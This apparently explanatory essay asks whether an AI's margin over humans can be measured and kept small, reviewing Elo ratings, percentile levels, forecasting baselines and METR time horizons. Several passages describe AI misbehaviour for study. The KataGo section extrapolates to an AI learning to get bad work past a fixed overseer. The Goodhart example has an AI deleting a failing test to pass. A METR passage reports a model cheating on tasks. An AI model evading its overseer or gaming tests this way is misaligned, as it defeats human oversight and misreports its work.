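# Can an AI's margin over humans be measured and deliberately kept small?

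## What it means for an AI to be slightly better than humans

A slightly superhuman AI does some task better than people do, but by so little that people can still follow its work and judge it. Writers on AI safety, the field that studies how to keep advanced AI systems from doing harm, often have such a system in mind when they describe how the development of powerful AI could go well. It might, for example, design a better bridge than the engineers who ordered it could, in a form those engineers can check within a week. An AI below human skill saves labour but finds little that people could not have found themselves, while one far above human skill may find a great deal that nobody can check. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, for instance, recommends handing safety work over only to AIs a bit above the minimum level that the work requires.

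An AI is slightly better than humans when its margin over them is small. The *margin* is how far the AI's performance on a stated task exceeds that of a stated group of humans under stated conditions. The *human baseline* is that group, with the time, tools and incentives they have. A *domain* is a class of tasks on which performance can be compared, such as chess, persuasion or programming. The *overseer* is the person or weaker AI that checks the stronger system's work.

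The case for keeping the margin small on purpose then rests on five premises:

1. The margin is a definite quantity.
2. People can measure it.
3. Some rule for training the system, or for choosing its outputs, can set the margin to a small value.
4. The margin stays near that value when the system moves to another domain, or works under other conditions.
5. A system with a small margin is safer than one with a large margin.

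The premises are less independent than a list suggests. A rule that held an AI close to human behaviour might keep the margin small even if nobody could measure it, so someone could give up the second premise and keep the third. The fourth is harder to give up. If developers set a small margin in programming and the same system turns out to be far better than its overseers at persuasion, the programming figure is not reassuring. A *leak* is growth of the margin in a domain or condition that the rule does not register.

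### Names for levels of ability

*Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the most careful set of names for how an AI compares with people. The dates, except those in the last two rows, come from the history of computer chess.

| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The AI can do nothing that its operators cannot do | 1966, against a master |
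| Infrahuman | Weaker than its operators, but capable of a surprising move | 1986, against a master |
| Par-human | Wins some contests and loses others | 1991, a home computer against a strong amateur |
| High-human | As good as exceptionally competent people | Just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | Always wins | 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice no longer improves its play | About 2016 |
| Strongly superhuman | Better by orders of magnitude, or by means that people do not understand | First signs in Go, 2017 |
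| Optimal | Perfect; no better play exists | Draughts, 2007 |

The table has no row for "slightly better than humans". It belongs somewhere between par-human and efficient, a period that lasted about 25 years in chess (the 2016 date is uncertain, as the article includes a request for a source). The order of the rows can also change. People can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly in an afternoon, so an optimal program has no margin over them. And an AI with odd blind spots can shock grandmasters with its play and still occasionally make a move that a grandmaster sees is wrong.

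That last case makes efficiency the threshold to watch when overseeing an AI. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* compares an efficient AI to the market for a heavily traded share. A person may be sure that today's price is off but cannot say in which direction, because traders would already have acted on any reason to expect a rise. Similarly, an overseer knows that an efficient AI makes mistakes but cannot identify one. Below that threshold, human corrections still improve the AI's work, even if it outperforms people every time.

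A second way of marking levels uses percentiles. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) uses them to define levels of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI as capable as a person at most tasks. "Competent" means at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" the 90th, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. The comparison group includes only people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, is rated Exceptional, and the modern chess program Stockfish is rated Superhuman.

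Percentiles measure how many people an AI outperforms, but not by how much. That is acceptable below the top of the scale. "Slightly better than the median programmer" could mean the 55th percentile, for example, and a developer could test for that. But a program slightly stronger than the world champion and one that never loses to any human both outperform 100% of people, so percentiles can't help a developer who wants to stop just above the best experts.

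An AI qualifies for a general level by reaching its threshold on most tasks, but it may be far above that threshold on some of them. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts AGI at the level of the median human and superintelligence above large collectives of experts, and it predicts that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. A system can therefore match the median human overall and still far exceed its overseers at some tasks, which is a problem for the fourth premise.

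### Which humans, and under what conditions

On one benchmark for forecasting, which means putting probabilities on future events, the best AI model's margin was positive over the public and negative over superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, while superforecasters scored 0.081. (This is the average squared gap between the forecast and what happened, so lower is better.) The median forecast from members of the public ranked 22nd, behind several AI models.

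The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 the best systems and the superforecaster median were too close to tell apart. That summer the forecasting platform Metaculus matched a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, far too little to rule out chance, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. However, four of the ten professionals individually finished above every bot, and when a team of all 274 bots replaced the ten best, the AI side fell 12 points behind. In the Metaculus Cup, another contest on the same platform, a bot was leading every human entrant on 20 August, with 661 points to the best human's 621, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*.

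In the summer of 2026, AI forecast about as well as a team of professionals, less well than the best individual members of that team, and better than the field in a different contest. These results don't contradict each other.

Even the claim that AI systems are level with superforecasters can be disputed. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* collects objections from superforecasters, whose work the firm sells. They object that the human scores came from a single round in 2024 and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. They also say that many questions concern weather, sport and financial data, where quick access to data matters more than judgment. Finally, they argue that because new AI systems enter every two weeks, one will eventually beat the superforecasters' score by luck.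 This last objection is strong. If twenty systems are exactly as good as the baseline, and each independently has a 5% chance of seeming better, the chance that at least one seems better is 64%.

The "expert" baseline also varies with which experts are tested. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* lists three human scores for it. Highly skilled people who had or were pursuing doctorates in other fields scored 22%. One group of experts in the right fields scored 81%, and another, recruited by OpenAI, scored 70%. A model that scored 75% would be 53 points above the non-experts, 5 points above OpenAI's experts, and 6 points below the other experts, even though the two expert groups are described in almost the same way.

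The human baseline also depends on what tools people have. Between 2006 and about 2016, by Arbital's dates, chess programs always beat unaided humans, but a human working with a program could still do better than a program alone. A program therefore had a large positive margin over an unaided grandmaster and a negative one over a grandmaster using a chess program. Morris and colleagues leave open whether human baselines should include such help, and suggest that the answer depends on the task. They argue that a self-driving car should be compared with a driver who has modern safety aids, since that is what the car would replace. Similarly, if overseers will have AI tools when they check a system's work, an unaided baseline overstates the system's margin over them.

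Whether an AI beats humans also depends on how long people can look at the material and whether they know the question first. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave people 960 questions about images, taken from ten benchmarks (standard tests for AI models), under four conditions. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either before the image or after it. They got 66.9% right with 80 milliseconds and the question afterwards, and 81.0% with the question first and no time limit. Of 20 AI models tested on the same questions, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second, so seven models were better than humans by the first score but not by the second.

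On longer tasks, too, a model's margin over humans depends on how much time the humans get, though this is harder to measure. FrontierMath consists of research-grade mathematics problems. Some 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, working in teams with internet access, together solved 35% of a set of these problems in four and a half hours. A model that solved 45% of the set would score ten percentage points higher, but it might well score lower than the same people if they had a month.

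Published comparisons between AI and humans rarely describe the human baseline in enough detail to interpret the margin. Kang and colleagues reviewed 101 papers that introduced image-question benchmarks. 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people behind it. Only one paper stated a time limit, and only one gave the screen resolution. Resolution can decide the result when a benchmark tests small details in large pictures. On the V\* benchmark, for example, the published human accuracy is 99%, but people looking at a fixed-size image on a screen reached at most 61% on a simplified version. These gaps in documentation make the margin impossible to reconstruct, though Kang and colleagues note that they don't mean the original studies were careless.

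*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, requires developers to describe their human baseline: how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, the conditions they worked under and any important difference from the AI's test. A developer with no human baseline has to explain why. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) objects that people disagree with one another and that a single "human-level" figure hides this variation, a problem that better reporting alone would not solve. If skilled people score between 60% and 90% on a test, with an average of 75%, an AI that scores 78% is slightly better than their average but clearly worse than many of them.

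Suppose all of this is in order: same tasks, same constraints, a proper group of experts. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) offers a formula for that situation. Let A be the AI's average quality over a family of tasks, H the experts' average quality, and s the standard error of the difference, which is the spread of the task-by-task differences divided by the square root of the number of tasks. The standardized margin is

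m = (A − H) / s

and the AI counts as superhuman on the family when m reaches a threshold such as 2. Now put in numbers. Say the AI leads by 2 points on average and the differences have a spread of 10 points. With 25 tasks, s is 10/5 = 2 and m is 1, so the AI does not qualify. With 400 tasks, s is 10/20 = 0.5 and m is 4, so it qualifies easily. The AI leads by 2 points in both cases. What grew was the tester's confidence that the lead is real. That is the right formula for deciding whether an AI is ahead at all, and the wrong one for deciding whether it is *slightly* ahead. For that, one needs the plain difference A − H, with an error bar, in units that mean something to the overseer.

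So the first premise holds in a weakened form. An AI's margin over humans is a definite quantity only when the task, baseline and conditions are fixed.

### Better answers, faster answers, more answers

Most of the comparisons so far score the quality of answers. A system can also exceed people by working faster or by running many copies of itself at once. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) combines all three in its sketch of superintelligence: a large number of systems, each more capable than the top human expert, running at 100 times human speed. At that speed, a system would do a 2,000-hour working year in 20 hours.

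A small margin in quality does not keep an AI's other advantages small. Suppose an AI writes legal memos exactly as well as the lawyer who reviews them, so its margin in quality is zero. The AI writes a memo in five minutes, but the lawyer needs an hour to check one. In an eight-hour day, the AI writes 96 memos and the lawyer checks 8. With ten copies of the AI running, the lawyer checks fewer than one memo in a hundred, so oversight fails even though the lawyer is competent to check any of them.

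### How wide the human range is

Stopping just above human level would be much easier if AI moved through the range of human ability in small steps than if it crossed the range in one jump. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has argued that the range is narrow. On a scale that also includes mice and possible machine minds, he places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side because their brains are nearly identical. If he is right, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range would soon pass the top, and a developer aiming slightly above it would probably overshoot.

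*The range of human intelligence*, by the research project AI Impacts, argues that the human range is wide. On the tasks people care about, human performance runs from nothing to world champion. In one Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero, while somebody scored 100. A 1957 study by William Shockley found that the best researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. The article says that the similarity of human brains does not prove the range is narrow, but also that a wide spread in performance does not prove machines will take long to cross it.

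Histories of particular tasks are better evidence. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the best human. Human Elo ratings, which are calculated from wins and losses, range from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. A program played at about 800 in 1957, though that estimate is thinly sourced, and in 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human has reached. By July 2020 the best program was rated 3558. Programs therefore gained about 43 points a year before passing the best humans and 47 a year afterwards, so the pace barely changed. At that pace, a developer who wanted to keep a program less than 100 points above the best human would have had about two years to stop improving it.

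The board game Go gave much less warning. According to Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), programs took more than 30 years to cross that range, from some time before 1987 to 2017. But near the end, they went from never having beaten a professional to beating one of the world's best players in six months, according to Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). In May 2017 the program AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, and by October a new version was winning 89 games in 100 against the May version. If the best Go program was ever only slightly better than the best human, that period lasted a matter of months. Go masters had also misjudged how far they were from perfect play. They had thought the gap was one or two handicap stones, but after facing AlphaGo some thought it was more like three or four.

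Outside games, the time AI takes to cross the range of human performance varies a good deal, and so does the quality of the human baselines. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) finds that programs for naming the object in a photograph took three years, from 2012 to 2015, to go from untrained to trained human level. The untrained level was the median of five people, who were the researchers and some friends. The trained level was the better of two annotators, who got 5.1% of images wrong. The program counted as superhuman got 4.5% wrong, a margin of 0.6 percentage points over one person.

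Recent language models have improved about as fast, across many more tasks. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab placed groups of people on a capability index, a single score fitted to results on many benchmarks, using only technical and scientific tests. The best models passed average humans in December 2022, skilled generalists in February 2024, and experts in the relevant field in May 2025, 29 months after passing average humans. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) also lists competition mathematics, software engineering tests and structured medical diagnosis among the tasks on which AI passed documented expert baselines between 2023 and 2026. According to the *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), models now reach the top of the scale within months on tests that their makers expected to stay hard for years. When every new model scores near the maximum on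 a test, the test cannot show whether the margin is small or large.

On the Policy Lab's index, average humans score 0.55, experts 2.54 and top performers, such as elite mathematicians, 4.53. The gap between experts and top performers is the same as the gap between average humans and experts, but this is probably a coincidence, because the scores depend on very few data points, often two to four per group. If the gap between experts and top performers is roughly that wide, an AI slightly better than experts would still be well within the human range, and some people could check its work, though they would be rare and expensive to hire.

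This matters more for the third premise than for the first two. A developer needs capability to increase in steps that are small compared with the target margin. Chess programs improved in such steps for decades, whereas AlphaGo's next version overshot within five months. We can't tell from this history whether a new domain will resemble chess or Go.

### Policies, proxies and distance

Proposals for setting the margin by rule share a few terms from machine learning, and one example can illustrate most of them. A programmer gives an AI a program that fails one of its ten automatic tests and asks the AI to fix it.

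A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its outputs, usually a probability distribution. For this bug, the AI's policy might be to rewrite the faulty function 70% of the time, patch around the fault 29% of the time, and delete the failing test 1% of the time.

A *reference policy* is the policy a system has to stay close to. It might be how human programmers handle a given bug, a model trained to imitate them, or the AI itself before further training. The hope is that staying close to a human reference will also keep the system close to human ability and habits.

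A *proxy reward* is a measurable score that stands in for what people want, and that a developer trains or tells the system to raise. Here the developer wants a working program, and the score is the share of the remaining tests that pass.

*Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Suppose the bug is so hard to fix that honest repairs still fail a test, while deleting the test gives a perfect score. Among human programmers, 1 in 100 deletes the test. If the AI draws ten repairs from the human distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it returns a deletion is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred draws it is 63%, and with a thousand it is practically certain. The score is a decent guide to ordinary human work, but selecting harder on it makes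 the AI more likely to return the rare repair that the score wrongly rates as best.

The remaining term is *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. For a policy P and a reference Q, take each possible output x and compute

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The divergence is in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms. If the reference is a fair coin and the policy is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5), or 0.020 nats per toss. It rises to 0.368 nats for a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, and to 0.693 nats (exactly 1 bit) for one that always lands heads.

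The KL divergence of a biased coin from a fair one is the average rate at which tosses provide evidence that the coin is biased. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, an observer needs about 150 tosses, on average, to reach odds of twenty to one in favour of "60% heads" over "fair". For a 90% coin, the observer needs about eight. Divergences over independent tosses add up, so a hundred tosses of the 60% coin have a total divergence of about 2 nats. A developer can limit how far a system strays from its reference by capping the total divergence, and this cap is called a *KL budget*.

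The distance between an AI and humans doesn't determine which is better. A coin that lands heads 40% of the time and one that lands heads 60% of the time are equally far from a fair coin, at 0.020 nats each, but a gambler who always bets on heads at even odds will tend to lose money with the first and make money with the second.

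## Measuring the margin with Elo ratings and human time

The second premise, that people can measure an AI's margin, has its best support in games. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating that turns a chess player's wins, draws and losses into a number, and the difference between two players' numbers predicts how they will score against each other. A draw counts as half a win. If one player's rating is d points higher, that player's expected score per game is

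E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

| Rating gap (d) | Stronger player's expected score | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
| 100 | 64% | 1.8 to 1 |
| 200 | 76% | 3.2 to 1 |
| 400 | 91% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 99% | 100 to 1 |

Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten.

To rate many players at once, a computer finds the ratings that make the recorded results most probable. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) describes the procedure in full. If there are only two players, and A beats B in 64 games out of 100 and loses the rest, the best-fitting gap is 400 × log₁₀(64/36), or about 100 points. Chess federations use a running version of this procedure, changing a player's rating after each game by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is 10 for leading players. At that K, a player with a 100-point lead gains 3.6 points for a win and loses 6.4 for a defeat. If the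 lead is accurate, these changes cancel out over many games.

The formula uses only the gap between two players' ratings, so adding 1,000 points to every rating would not change the predictions. A rating of 2900 therefore places a program slightly above the best human only if games link the two, directly or through other players.

When games link human and program ratings, Elo gives "slightly better" a clear meaning. Against a program rated 100 points higher, a grandmaster would score about a third of the available points. But small gaps take many games to measure. After 64 wins and 36 losses, a tester can be 95% confident only that the gap is between about 30 and 180 rating points. Narrowing that to 20 points either way takes about 1,260 games, and a leading grandmaster plays perhaps a hundred serious games a year.

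### When people stop winning

If an AI plays 100 games against the best human and wins them all, the best-fitting Elo gap is infinite, because a larger gap always makes that result more probable. The games do establish a lower bound. An AI that wins each game with probability p wins all 100 with probability p¹⁰⁰, which is below 5% when p is below 97.05%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the win rate is at least 97.05%, which corresponds to a gap of about 600 points, but the true gap could be as large as 3,000 points or more.

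Playing more games raises the bound very slowly. A thousand straight wins raise it to about 1,000 points, and each further 400 points takes ten times as many games. To establish a gap of 1,500 points, a person would have to lose about 17,000 games in a row, which would take about 46 years at one game a day.

A developer who wants a small margin only needs to know whether the gap is still small, not whether it is 700 points or 1,700. Twenty straight wins are enough to put the gap above 300 points. The loss of resolution is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to know how far past human level a system has gone.

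Ratings for superhuman programs come from chains of games. Program B plays people, C plays B, D plays C, and the rater adds up the rating gaps. According to AI Impacts, the best chess program of 2020 was rated 676 points above the human record. At that gap, the record holder would be expected to score 2% against it, equivalent to four draws and 96 losses in 100 games. Hardly any games exist to check this, because leading players stopped playing serious matches against top programs after 2006.

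Without such games, human and program ratings can drift relative to each other. Human ratings shift when players leave with more or fewer points than they brought, and also when a federation changes its rules. In March 2024 FIDE, the international chess federation, raised ratings below 2000 to correct this kind of drift, and a player rated 1500 went to 1700. Every program's measured margin over that player shrank by 200 points, although the change didn't reflect any difference in how well either played.

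The Elo gap between two programs depends on the starting positions of their games. The best programs nearly always draw from the normal starting position, so tournaments start them from positions that already favour one side (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). Suppose the better program wins 10 games in 100 from the normal position and draws the rest. It scores 55%, a gap of 35 points. From lopsided positions it might win 50 and draw 50, scoring 75%, a gap of 191 points. Both figures are correct, but a chain of ratings built from games that start in lopsided positions climbs much faster.

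Adding up the links also requires the odds to multiply. If A beats B three times in four, and B beats C three times in four, the odds of A beating C have to be 3 × 3, or nine to one, but nothing guarantees that. In a game with a lot of luck, A might beat C only 76% of the time. The two links would then add up to a gap of 382 Elo points, while direct play between A and C would give 200. Bertrand and colleagues (2022) show in *On the Limitations of Elo* that Elo can misjudge players even in elementary games where the better player is always more likely to win. They propose giving each player two numbers, one for skill and one for consistency. The problem is acute for superhuman programs because their ratings come only from a chain.

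### Cycles, and who else is in the pool

Rating each player with a single number also assumes that players can be ranked from weakest to strongest, which isn't possible in rock-paper-scissors. A player who always chooses rock, one who always chooses paper and one who always chooses scissors get the same rating, so the formula predicts an even contest between any two of them, even though the winner is certain.

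*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi and colleagues, 2018) demonstrates that when programs beat each other in a cycle, the choice of entrants can decide their ranking. Take three programs: A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Their Elo ratings are equal. If a second copy of C is added, B has two opponents that it nearly always beats, and A has two that it nearly always loses to. Elo ratings fitted to a full round of games then put B about 180 points above A, which predicts that B will beat A 74% of the time, even though A still wins 99% of their games. If the extra entrant is a copy of B instead, A comes out about 90 points ahead of B. If A were a person and B an AI, the tester could make the margin positive or negative by choosing which other programs to enter.

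Balduzzi and colleagues offer a remedy called Nash averaging. It weights each opponent by how often two people would choose it if each picked a program to play for them and both chose optimally. Copies of a program share one weight, so adding a copy changes nothing, and the three programs come out equal. In a pool without cycles, however, all the weight goes to the best player. Once one AI in the pool beats every person, the people no longer affect anybody's score, so the method is a poor way to measure a margin over humans.

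How often cycles occur depends on the level of play. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) groups players by rating and finds many cycles among mid-rated players and few among the highest-rated, a pattern shaped like a spinning top. It would be reassuring if cycles stayed rare above human level, because the ratings in dispute are the highest ones. The best evidence that they don't comes from Go.

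### A weak Go program that beats a superhuman one

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) set out to defeat KataGo, then the strongest Go program that anyone could download. They trained a second program, the adversary, by having it play repeatedly against KataGo, which stayed fixed. The adversary could use KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies. It learned only from its own moves and never played anyone else.

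Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search (without looking ahead) by luring KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the attack. The new adversary lets KataGo build a group of stones that loops round on itself, then captures the whole group, a danger KataGo doesn't detect in time. This adversary won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions a move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions a move.

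An adversary program won 1,007 of 1,052 games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, which is a lead of about 540 points by Elo's formula. Yet the adversary loses to amateurs, who lose to professionals, who lose to KataGo. No set of ratings can fit all four results.

KataGo had a large margin over human experts until they learned the looping trick. They then used it, without a computer's help, to beat KataGo and other superhuman programs consistently. So a rating can also go out of date because the opponents learn something.

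Repairs have had limited success. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained to resist the attack still had the underlying weakness. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the original attack, tried three defences: training on hand-made examples of the trick, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some of these stopped the known attacks, but none withstood a newly trained adversary.

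An AI therefore has at least two margins in the same domain. Its average-case margin is over people who play normally, and its worst-case margin is over people who have looked for its weaknesses. Elo ratings from ordinary games measure only the average-case margin. KataGo's average-case margin is very large, but its worst-case margin was negative at the time of these experiments.

The result is more worrying if the AI is the adversary and a human overseer is its target. The adversary was a poor Go player by any ordinary test, but it beat the far stronger KataGo because it had trained against KataGo, which did not adapt. An AI that trained against one fixed overseer might learn to get bad work past that overseer while its rating in the domain stayed at or below human level. This is an inference from a board game, and human overseers can change their habits, which KataGo could not. Still, a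 developer who measures a small average-case margin has learned little about what the AI could do to a particular person it has trained against. How large a rating gap an overseer can tolerate is a separate question that depends on the oversight task.

### Ratings for chatbots

Public chatbot rankings use the same mathematics. On Arena, a website launched in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one. The site calculates ratings from the votes. A 100-point lead means voters prefer the leader's answer about 64% of the time.

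People vote on Arena but don't compete, so we can't tell from the ratings where human level is. If a new model is rated 100 points above its predecessor, it may have overtaken a competent person, or both models may be better than that person, or both worse.

Voters also reward things other than ability. Longer and more neatly formatted answers tend to win, and since 2024 the site has offered rankings statistically corrected for length and style. Voters often can't tell whether an answer is true. Developers can also choose which version to enter. Singh and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

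Adding answers written by people would give the ratings a human level, and the gap between that level and an AI's rating would measure the AI's margin in winning votes. It is doubtful that the gap would measure a margin in anything else. Lewis argues that Elo suits games because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. Outside games, ability and the chance of winning can differ. A student whose chance of outscoring a classmate on a maths test rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88% has gained equal steps on the Elo scale, but there's no reason to think the student has learned an equal amount of mathematics at each step.

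### Human time as a unit

Most work has no opponent. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, measures a model's ability at such work by how long the same tasks take people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, and METR later expanded the set to 228. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take people a few seconds. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another takes about an hour, and rewriting a slow trading simulator to run on graphics chips takes about eight.

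METR pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI then attempts the same tasks several times each, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the AI's chance of success, t is the time the task takes people, and β controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The *50% time horizon*, h, is the task length at which the AI succeeds half the time. This is Elo's curve in another form, with the task as the opponent and the logarithm of human time as the task's rating.

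For example, if h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the AI completes 82% of one-hour tasks, 50% of twelve-hour tasks and 22% of hundred-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, is only about 1.2 hours, so an AI with a "twelve-hour horizon" is reliable only on much shorter tasks.

Horizons have grown quickly. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In November, METR published results from a new set of longer tasks. By then, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons were doubling every 3.6 months.

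The error bars have grown too, because a test can put an upper bound on an AI's ability only if the AI fails some of the tasks. Elo gaps become hard to measure after a run of straight wins for much the same reason. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's Joel Becker as saying that adding or removing a single task could move the estimate to 8 hours or to 20. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable on the 228-task set, which has only five tasks at least that long. In June 2026, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper bound on the model's ability (METR 2026).

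The way cheating is scored can change the result even more. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in the same month, cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the model's horizon as 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves those attempts out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

A model's estimated horizon can fall when its results improve. In a March note on its methods, METR (2026) changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes into successes. The estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the best-fitting curve is steeper without those failures. A developer could therefore bring a model under a ceiling on the horizon by making the model more reliable at trivial tasks.

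Equal multiples of human time also don't represent equal steps for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A rule that let each model have, say, twice its predecessor's horizon would allow larger gains in ability at some points on the scale than at others.

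The human times are uncertain. In its March note, METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For tasks that no one completed under timed conditions, METR relies on estimates, and 80% of those fall within a factor of four. When METR (2026) enlarged the set in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Faisal reports that human times in the November set are also mostly estimates.

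These errors affect the estimated time horizons far more than the rate at which they grow. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's method is therefore much better for measuring how fast models improve than for measuring where they stand relative to people, which is what a developer aiming for a small margin needs to know.

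### Why a long horizon is not a margin over humans

In a January note, METR (2026) describes an AI's horizon as the amount of human labour it can replace with a 50% success rate, and AI systems usually finish the tasks they solve much faster than people do. A week-long horizon therefore doesn't mean that an AI is superhuman or that it can work for a week without supervision.

An Elo gap of zero means that two players are equal, but no time horizon marks the point at which an AI equals people, because the calculation leaves out how often people succeed. METR uses only successful human attempts to set a task's length, and many attempts fail. In the largest group of tasks in the original set, 286 of 558 human attempts (51%) succeeded. An AI that completed half of those tasks would be about level with those people. The same AI would be far behind a group that nearly always succeeded, but its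 time horizon could be the same in both cases.

Averages over tasks also hide large differences. According to METR's horizons page, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. On the tasks it always completed, it was also several times faster than an expert. A developer who wanted a small margin would have to worry about those tasks, whatever the overall horizon was.

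The choice of human baseline matters here, as it did for exam scores. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, like a contractor on the first day. Kwa and colleagues found that such contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours.

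The figures are lower again for work that a computer can't mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal puts the internal figures at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. The work differs as well as the marking, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but differences this large make it unsafe to assume that a horizon measured on test tasks applies to office work.

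*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November report, tried to cover some of this ground with tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI ability for METR to use, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The second task gives a margin in the proper sense, since people and AI did the same work. AI was behind on it, while its time horizon on software was about a week.

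A tester could measure an AI's margin over humans on METR-style tasks by giving both the same time limit and comparing how often each succeeds, but this would be expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Having ten people attempt each of twenty such tasks would cost at least $1.6 million and provide a human baseline for only one kind of work at one time limit.

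## How small a margin oversight needs

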